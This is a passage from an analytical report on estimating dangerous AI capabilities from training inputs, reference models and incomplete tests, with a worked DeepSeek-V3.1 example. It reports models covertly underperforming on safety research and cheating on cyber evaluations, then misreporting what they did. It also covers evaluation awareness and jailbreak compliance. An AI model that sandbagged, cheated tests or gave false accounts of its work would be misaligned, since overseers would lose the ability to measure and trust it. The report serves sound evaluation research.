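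Results on "Zero Energy", a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, show how abrupt the change can be. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. It seems fair to treat the result as a lower bound on what the two Astra models can do, and as a serious warning about similarly capable models that no outsider has tested.

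### AI research

The danger in AI research is that models could speed up the development of stronger models faster than people can check them. METR's time horizon is the usual measure here. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is:

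p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of less than 7 hours, so METR's headline figures and AISI's should never go on the same chart.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours. In January, METR (2026) had estimated about 131 days for models since 2023, or sevenfold growth a year.

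METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That error is tolerable for forecasting, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months it shifts a forecast date by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which is more worrying because it could change the doubling time itself.

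The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble research, since most have answers that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Companies' records of their own work also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents succeeded alone on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in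 AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart or the Epoch index dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

I think Naam is right about the level but less clearly about the trend. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of tasks they could complete at that modest level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it would have grown nearly fourfold, and we can't tell from these figures whether it did. Naam's comparison uses 80% reliability, where growth was slower.

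Models can also be dangerous before they can do whole projects alone. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace with people still in charge. The Indian Express reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Some of the gap between 12 and 2 reflects individual gains that don't carry over to the company's progress, and some may come from inflated self-reports. The acceleration came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, so a horizon measured on public models will tend to be too low for the developer with the most to accelerate.

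### Comparing an untested model with a tested one

A reference model avoids many of these problems, because uncertainties that the two models share cancel out. The method goes as follows:

1. Choose the tested model most like the untested one. A version built on the same pretrained weights is best, then an earlier model from the same developer, then another company's model with similar training and general scores.
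2. List every difference in inputs, including pretraining compute, training data, reinforcement learning, distillation, tools and the computation available for each answer.
3. For each difference, ask whether it could have added the dangerous ability, and then ask the same about all of them together.

If no difference between the two models could have given the untested model an ability that the reference model lacks, the reference model's failure on a thorough test supports an upper bound on the untested model's ability. The reference model's success supports a lower bound if no difference could have removed the ability.

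A company might take a model that failed demanding tests in both biology and cybersecurity and train it further on programming tasks. The pretrained knowledge is the same and programming tasks teach no virology, so the earlier failure is fairly good evidence that the new model would also fail the biology tests, unless the extra training made it much better at reasoning through unfamiliar problems. The cybersecurity result doesn't carry over in this way, because practice at programming could add the missing ability. The same pair of models can therefore support an upper bound on one dangerous ability but not on another, so an examiner has to assess each danger separately.

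When the models are from different generations, a measured trend can be used to estimate the difference between them. Suppose the reference model has an 80% cyber horizon of 2 hours, the untested model is nine months newer, and the worrying attack would take an expert 20 hours. The untested model's horizon would be about 4.4 hours with AISI's older doubling time of 8 months, or 7.5 hours with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on cyber benchmarks, and an equal lead would raise the second estimate to 21 hours. So the comparison can't rule the attack out, even though both trend estimates are well below 20 hours.

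### The EU's version of the comparison

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a formal version of this argument. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model with respect to one particular risk. The developer must know the reference model well, including its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

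- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

One advantage of meeting them is that the developer does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk. This makes sense for a company that releases many small variations on one model, because repeating every test would take up evaluators' time for little benefit.

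The conditions are harder for outsiders to use. The second requires scores from the new model, so a model that nobody has run can't meet it. The third refers only to known differences, so it is easier to satisfy for an outsider who knows almost nothing than for a developer with full records. Outsiders should therefore count every input the developer has not disclosed as a possible difference.

### When the comparison fails

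A reference model may have been closer to success than its score suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, and an examiner could easily have taken this as proof that it was far from succeeding, but later OpenAI models solved the range every time. An all-or-nothing test gives the same score to a model that can't begin an attack and one that fails at the last step, so the examiner should find out how far the reference model got. Weak elicitation also makes a model seem further from success than it is.

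Small differences can also accumulate. A developer might compare each new version with the previous one and correctly find no important change each time. But ten steps of one index point each would add up to the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's index. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the last fully tested model, however long ago it was tested.

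The most common problem for outsiders is that they don't know everything that went into training a model. A model with less compute than its reference may have been trained on the outputs of a stronger model, and a laboratory with a biology programme may have added data that no public document mentions. The comparison is also weaker if people access the two models differently, for example if one has open weights and the other is a monitored service.

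Finally, a comparison can go out of date even if neither model changes. If someone publishes a better biological design tool, a general model that was harmless without the tool may become useful to an attacker, and so may every model that an examiner cleared by comparison with that model. The examiner should record which reference model each estimate relies on, because new evidence that a reference model is dangerous means that every estimate based on it needs to be reviewed.

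## Adding the results of incomplete tests

An examiner can estimate roughly how likely a model is to have a dangerous ability by comparing it with a reference model. The examiner often also has a few test results, perhaps from a short outside evaluation or from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. A genuine success sets a lower bound on the model's ability, even if the test was poor. A failure is harder to interpret, because how much it should lower the estimate depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it.

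### How much a failed test should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here with odds:

odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The detection rate d is the chance that a model with the ability passes the test, and f is the chance that a model without it passes.

Suppose the inputs and a reference model suggest an 80% chance that the ability is present, or odds of 4 to 1. The model then fails a test that no model could pass without the ability, so f is zero.

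| Detection rate | Odds after the failure | Probability that the ability is present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 20% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |

After the 90% test, the ability is more likely to be absent than present, which reverses the original estimate. After the 50% test, it is still twice as likely to be present as absent. The 20% test barely changes the estimate.

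Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats can miss the ability for different reasons. If a model fails three independent tests that each detect the ability 50% of the time, the probability that it has the ability falls from 80% to 33%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would withhold it on every test of this kind, and that each test otherwise detects it 90% of the time. One failure then lowers the probability from 80% to 53%, and no number of further failures can bring it below 44%.

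An evaluator can estimate the detection rate by giving the same test, with the same budget, to a model known to have the ability. For example, a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If its true success rate is 30%, an evaluator with time for one attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time, compared with 34% for three attempts and 3% for ten.

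### Too little access or time

Charnock and colleagues sort outside evaluators' access into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, and receive minimal information about it. AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and substantial information about the model. AL3 gives evaluators full access, including fine-tuning, and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be enough to evaluate a minor update, while a step change in ability calls for AL3.

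The score is a lower bound on the model's capability at every level, but a failure at a higher level is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. A failure at AL1 may only mean that the evaluators chose the wrong prompts. At AL2 they can also see how much probability the model gave to the right answer, which makes a small test less noisy. Fine-tuning at AL3 comes closest to what someone who stole the weights could do.

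Test results also depend on how much time evaluators have. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing group, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the longest evaluations last more than 20 working days. Evaluators who can use only the commercial version may also face limits on how often they can query it. If a model fails 20 independent runs of a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), compared with 1.5% after 200 failures. Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

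### Refusals, weak elicitation and easy tests

A refusal is a missing answer, so counting it as wrong can understate what the model knows. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 45 right and refuses the other 40. Its score is 45%, but it might know anywhere from 45% to 85% of the answers. If it refuses every question, the score is uninformative. Evaluators can largely avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, and switching off any filters around it. This doesn't require seeing the model's internals, so AL1 access can be enough if the developer cooperates.

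A score is also a lower bound when elicitation is weak. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easier to compare, but it has used up to 100 million in other experiments. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that recent models benefit most from the larger budgets. A fixed cap can therefore understate both a new model's ability and its lead over older ones.

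When a test is too easy, the score is a lower bound that gives little idea of how much more the model can do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Harder tests are expensive to build. Just timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. Easy tests are still good for ruling abilities out, because a model that tries and fails at the basics of a subject is unlikely to manage the advanced parts.

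### Evaluation awareness

Models now often recognise that they may be in a test. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In tests by the UK's AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

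Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. It looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company's wording leaves even this frequency unclear. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures come from different measures, so they don't form a trend.

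The audits and AISI's alignment tests also provide little evidence about dangerous abilities, because they examine how a model chooses to behave. Awareness of being tested is a serious problem for them, since a model that behaves well only when watched would pass. In a test of ability, a model that recognises the test might still do its best. Its successes set a lower bound on its ability either way, and its failures are weaker evidence of inability only if awareness makes it perform worse. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. AISI likewise warns that awareness may change how models behave and make its results less reliable. Until someone measures the effect on ability tests, an examiner should assume a lower detection rate but needn't discard the scores.

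### Deliberate underperformance

A low score is not evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model was holding back. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research tasks without telling the user. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, one researcher's project on sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly with a different model.

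To measure the problem, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the other. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

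Most of the gap (4.7 of 6 points) remained after OpenAI excluded explicit refusals and every run in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points after OpenAI also excluded every run in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's motives, but it doesn't help much with the estimate, because an overcautious model might also have doubts about the work involved in tests of dangerous abilities. The experiment covered only coding, so the size of any gap in biology is unknown. In cybersecurity, Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so any reluctance it had didn't prevent success there.

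Examiners could borrow OpenAI's paired design, since it doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. If a model scores higher on a harmless-looking version of a task than on a hazardous-looking one of equal difficulty, the lower score understates its ability. Equal scores are weaker evidence of full effort, because the model might hold back on both.

Reading a model's reasoning used to give more assurance about its test results. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically in its tests, partly from an automated review of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the scores were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same methods are less convincing for the models of late 2026. AISI finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI's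 system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the news site Transformer, says that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### Cheating

If a model cheats, its score may not even be a lower bound on its capabilities. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, so an examiner can't assume that a weaker model earned its score without cheating.

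Cheating raises f, the chance that a model without the ability passes the test. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by d/f, where d is the test's detection rate. Suppose we estimate from training compute and data that a model has a 10% chance of having the ability, and it then passes a test with a 90% detection rate. If 5% of models without the ability would pass, the probability rises to 67%. If cheating lets 30% of them pass, it rises only to 25%. Checking how the model got its answers can therefore matter more than running the test again. AISI does this with manual review and an automated monitor.

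### Results with the evidence removed

Some outside assessments are published with much of their evidence missing. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR could still disclose how much access it had received and whether a finding depended on redacted material. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details could give other companies a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

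Outsiders can treat such a conclusion as a test result whose reliability depends on the assessor. METR had internal benchmark scores and about 15 staff interviews. It has also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, so it deserves more trust when it reports good news. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) found that the AI research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

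In the November assessment, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outsiders should therefore rely on this finding much less than on METR's confident conclusion that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

### When the inputs and the tests disagree

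A test score that differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain is evidence about both the test and the prediction. Suppose the score predicted from the inputs is 70%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, about the typical error of the best forecasting method that Pimpale and colleagues tried. A test with 50 questions adds a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the combined standard error is √(8² + 6.5²), or about 10 points. A score of 62% could easily be due to chance, but a score of 40% would be almost three standard errors below the prediction and would need an explanation.

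When a score is far below the prediction, the examiner should first try stronger elicitation, with better tools, more tokens and, if possible, a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Which scores are low can also suggest the cause. If a model does as well as predicted in general biology and badly only in virology, the likely causes are filtered training data, refusals or withheld effort. Low scores in every subject suggest a broken test or an overestimate of the training compute or data. If several different attempts at elicitation fail to raise the score, the examiner should lower the estimate of the model's capabilities.

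A small shortfall can be hard to explain. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the biology tests for the company's "High" risk threshold, but slightly better on those for the stricter "Critical" threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worries about evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and the model shows more signs of such awareness than its predecessor did. The drop could also be noise, or an effect of OpenAI's changes to when the model refuses high-risk requests.

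A score far above the prediction may mean that the test questions were in the model's training data (contamination). If a model has memorised 30% of the answers and can work out half of the rest, it will score 65% on the old questions and 50% on new ones of equal difficulty. Testing the model on new questions and checking for cheating will therefore expose much of the error.

If the score stays high on new questions, the estimate of the inputs was probably too low. The developer may have distilled a stronger model or used far more reinforcement learning than it disclosed. The examiner should then raise the estimates for the model's other abilities, since the same hidden training may have improved them.

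Examiners who recheck only surprising scores will tend to move those scores towards the prediction, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it is. They can limit this bias by choosing the checks in advance and applying some of them to unsurprising scores too.

### The assumptions behind a passed safety test

Developers often present a model's failure on dangerous tasks as evidence that it is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind this argument:

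- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks, which stand in for the dangerous ones, would fail the dangerous ones too.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

The probability that these assumptions hold limits the detection rate. If each has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, and the tests work only when all three hold, they will catch a dangerous model about 51% of the time. That is close to the test with a 50% detection rate in the table, which lowered the probability that a model is dangerous only from 80% to 67%.

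Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three for misuse. For a model that causes harm on its own, they see no clear way to justify the second or third, and they consider the first substantially harder to justify than for misuse. Such a model might find a route to harm that doesn't require the skills in the test.

Forecasting a future model's dangers from tests of current ones takes seven assumptions. Three of them apply the same ideas to future threats and to precursor abilities, the milder skills that evaluators treat as warning signs. The other four are that:

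- the precursors must appear before the dangerous ability
- the gap in compute between the two is large enough for tests to catch the precursors in time
- evaluators are tracking every input that makes models more capable
- their forecasts from those inputs are accurate.

The gap in compute between a dangerous ability and its precursor matters because developers test only at intervals. If the dangerous ability appears at three times the compute of its precursor, and a developer tests after each fourfold increase, a model could go from lacking the precursor to having the dangerous ability between two tests.

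An estimate from inputs depends directly on the last two assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators might be able to track the inputs if developers had to report them honestly, but noted that forecasts had no track record. Forecasts now have a short one, which includes the underestimate of progress on Cybench. An input estimate can help with one weakness of tests, because a model can't lower the estimate by refusing or holding back. Neither the tests nor the estimate will cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

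Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and stop development when the justifications are inadequate. They also say that developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions. A strict version of the rule would therefore stop work on the most advanced models immediately. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even if regulators didn't stop development, because readers could see, for example, that a developer's claim of low biological risk depends on a week of testing with a model that refused many of the questions.

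## A full estimate worked through and checked: DeepSeek-V3.1

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and published its size and the number of tokens it was pretrained on. The next month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published test results for it. This makes V3.1 convenient for working through a whole estimate and checking the answer. V3.1 is behind today's frontier and is no longer DeepSeek's best model. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, in April 2026 the newer V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

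The assumptions and predictions below are this report's own and use none of DeepSeek's benchmark scores. But CAISI's results were already public at the time of the estimate, so this is a weaker test than a forecast from August 2025 would have been.

### Counting the compute

The pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual formula. To make V3.1, DeepSeek trained the V3 base model on another 839 billion tokens, 630 billion of them in passages of up to 32,000 tokens and 209 billion in passages of up to 128,000. The formula gives:

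6 × (37 × 10^9) × (0.839 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is then about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The figure for the extra tokens is probably too low, because the formula undercounts the work on long passages. V3's training gives an idea of how large the error is. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes two long-passage phases of 1,000 steps each, totaling about 126 billion tokens. They took 119,000 GPU hours, or about 5.2 times as many per token as ordinary pretraining. If V3.1's extra tokens took as many GPU hours each, and the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining, they would add about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 4.3 × 10^24. That is probably too high, since three quarters of the extra tokens were in the shorter of the two passage lengths.

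DeepSeek did not publish the compute for V3.1's post-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* adds up the published figures for the post-training of R1, a reasoning model built on the same V3 base, and gets about 147,000 GPU hours, or 5% of V3's total. (About 101,000 of those hours went into R1-Zero. The earlier estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pretraining must be too high, because it would require the chips to run at nearly twice their 16-bit peak speed.) We assume that V3.1's total compute is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to within a factor of 1.3.

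V3.1 looks unimpressive by raw compute. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from March 2025, gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. V3.1 used a sixth as much as GPT-4, which was more than two years older, and less than a hundredth as much as Grok 3.

### Choosing a reference model and an efficiency factor

The best reference among models tested before August 2025, excluding DeepSeek's own, is probably OpenAI's o1. Both o1 and V3.1 were trained to reason, so the tenfold correction for that training roughly cancels. o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed. This report assumes it was the same as GPT-4's, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, to within a factor of 4.

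V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o. If efficiency triples every year, it grew by a factor of 1.9 in that time. Multiplying this by 4, the estimated gain Chinese developers get from distillation, gives 7.6. Allowing for the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between improvements lowers this to about 4, which this report uses as the middle value.

The distillation factor is especially doubtful for V3.1. DeepSeek says it trained the V3 base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include synthetic data. According to Stanford CRFM's report, DeepSeek also says that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So V3 may have learned something from stronger models without any deliberate distillation at that stage.

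This report assumes that the efficiency factor could be off by a factor of 6 in either direction. The low value would mean that DeepSeek's methods and later training were somewhat worse than OpenAI's. The high value is close to 21, the value that would result from a catch-up rate of 17 times a year and the full gain from distillation.

| | Efficiency factor | Effective compute (FLOP, relative to o1's methods) | Share of o1's assumed compute |
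| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.67 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 4 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 0.67 |
| High | 24 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 |

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls V3 extremely good for its compute compared with its peers. That judgement would justify a higher factor, but the estimate leaves it out because it depends on V3's test results.

This report does not adjust the estimate for training data in either direction. DeepSeek used a larger share of mathematics and code than for its previous model, but did not publish the proportions. It says it filtered out hate speech, pornography, violence and spam but does not mention filtering out hazardous biology or hacking, so the data gives no reason to lower the estimate for any hazardous subject.

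### Combining the errors

The comparison with o1 depends on three uncertain numbers. Treating each error as a 90% range, and the three as independent, gives:

| Source of error | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the combined variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3.1's training compute | 1.3 | 0.11 | 1% |
| o1's training compute | 4 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Efficiency | 6 | 0.78 | 62% |

√(0.11² + 0.60² + 0.78²) ≈ 0.99

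Since 10^0.99 is about 9.8, the ratio of V3.1's effective compute to o1's is uncertain by about a factor of 10 either way. The efficiency factor contributes the most to this uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would reduce the uncertainty to about a factor of 4, whereas knowing V3.1's training compute exactly would reduce it only to a factor of 9.6.

### The predictions

For general ability, this report assumes that ten times the effective compute adds 15 index points, because o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the ECI and its reasoning training was worth about a factor of 10. (Both models were out by August 2025, but nobody had published these scores.) With two thirds of o1's compute, V3.1 should score about 140, with a range of 125 to 155, compared with o1's 142.5.

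For scientific knowledge, Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Applying that rate to o1's score of 77% gives an estimate of 75% for V3.1, with a range of 63% to 87%.

The cybersecurity prediction starts from a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that the best models would score 66% on Cybench in January 2026 and 90% around December 2026. An S-shaped curve through those two points gives 49% for August 2025. The best model tested before that month, o3, has an index score of 149, so V3.1 would be about 9 points behind it. At 13.6 points a year, that is a lag of eight months. Moving back eight months along the curve gives a predicted score of 24% for V3.1, with a range of 5% to 66% that reflects only the uncertainty in its index score.

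All three ranges are too narrow because they cover only the uncertainty in effective compute and leave out any error in the slopes or in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast.

### What CAISI found

CAISI tested V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1) against four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

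NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, lists these scores (in percent):

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
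| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |

The cyber scores are imprecise. CAISI's version of Cybench has 40 tasks, so a score of 40% has a standard error of nearly 8 points, and its CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks. When NIST later searched its test logs for cheating, it found three cases of GPT-5 solving a Cybench task by looking up the answer online. It found none for R1 or R1-0528, so GPT-5's lead on that benchmark may be slightly exaggerated.

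CAISI's software scores also tend to be lower than other evaluators', which NIST attributes to differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. DeepSeek reported 66.0% for V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, 11 points more than CAISI measured. On GPQA, however, DeepSeek reported 80.1% and CAISI measured 79.3%. Epoch AI likewise found that most developers' own GPQA scores are close to the ones it measured independently.

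In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes open models, attacks the evaluation as politics presented as science. The essay is polemical, but some of its criticism is about method. Hartford objects that outsiders can't reproduce results on CAISI's private benchmarks. This matters for CVE-Bench, because CAISI uses a non-public version, but much less for Cybench and GPQA, which anyone can run. Hartford also objects that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek's models with other open ones such as Llama or Mistral. That is only partly right, because CAISI did include OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights. NIST's announcement does give some reason for suspicion, since it quotes the Secretary of Commerce saying that the results show American AI "dominates". I still think the scores are good enough to check an estimate this rough.

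### Where the estimate was right and wrong

CAISI gave no overall index score in 2025, so checking the first prediction requires converting its results to index points. GPT-5's odds of solving a task were about 2.1 times V3.1's, averaged with equal weight over cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. In Ho and colleagues' formula, that ratio corresponds to a gap of about 7 index points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. Epoch AI's index fixes GPT-5 at 150, so V3.1 would be at about 143. Slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 would give 141 and 147.

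| | Predicted | Range | From CAISI's results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (index) | 140 | 125 to 155 | about 143 |
| Scientific knowledge (GPQA) | 75% | 63% to 87% | 79.3% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 24% | 5% to 66% | 40.0% |

The science prediction was off by only 4 points, mostly because the reference model was well chosen. Someone who ignored the efficiency corrections and read V3.1's score off Denain's trend, starting from the guessing rate of 25% at 10^24 FLOP, would have predicted about 32%.

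The cybersecurity prediction was much too low, mainly because it relied on a forecast that underestimated every leading model. The forecast implied a score of 49% for the best model of August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The estimate of the gap between V3.1 and the best model was more accurate. It implied that the best model's odds of solving a task would be three times V3.1's, and GPT-5's were about four times V3.1's. V3.1's result fell inside the predicted range of 5% to 66%, but a range that wide was likely to contain the result and would not have helped much in judging the danger.

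The estimate also treated V3.1 as equally far behind in every subject, but GPT-5's odds of success were 1.4 times V3.1's in science and 3.7 times in cybersecurity. This difference may come from how V3.1 uses tools. DeepSeek's model card describes general tool calls with reasoning mode off and a separate format for search tools with it on. Cyber tasks need more than search tools, so V3.1's reasoning training may have helped less on them than on written questions.

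The calculation did not address safeguards. CAISI found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

### The fact that would have helped most

The most useful missing input was how DeepSeek trained V3.1 after pretraining, and on what. R1 and V3.1 share the V3 base, and their known training compute differs by at most a quarter, so an estimate from compute would give them almost the same scores. Their MMLU-Pro scores are within 2 points of each other, but V3.1 scored more than twice as high as R1 on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek says post-training greatly improved V3.1's tool use and performance on agent tasks. It didn't publish the amount of post-training compute or the number of practice tasks, so an outsider could have predicted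 that V3.1 would score higher on such tasks, but not by how much.

An independent test of R1-0528 would have helped even more. Someone who had CAISI's scores for that model in August 2025 and assumed that V3.1 would match them would have been off by an average of 2.9 points across the eight benchmarks. Their prediction for Cybench would have been 35.5%, much closer to the measured 40.0% than the 24% from the long calculation. Their largest error would have been 10 points, on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek had announced improvements.

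### The same estimate without parameters or tokens

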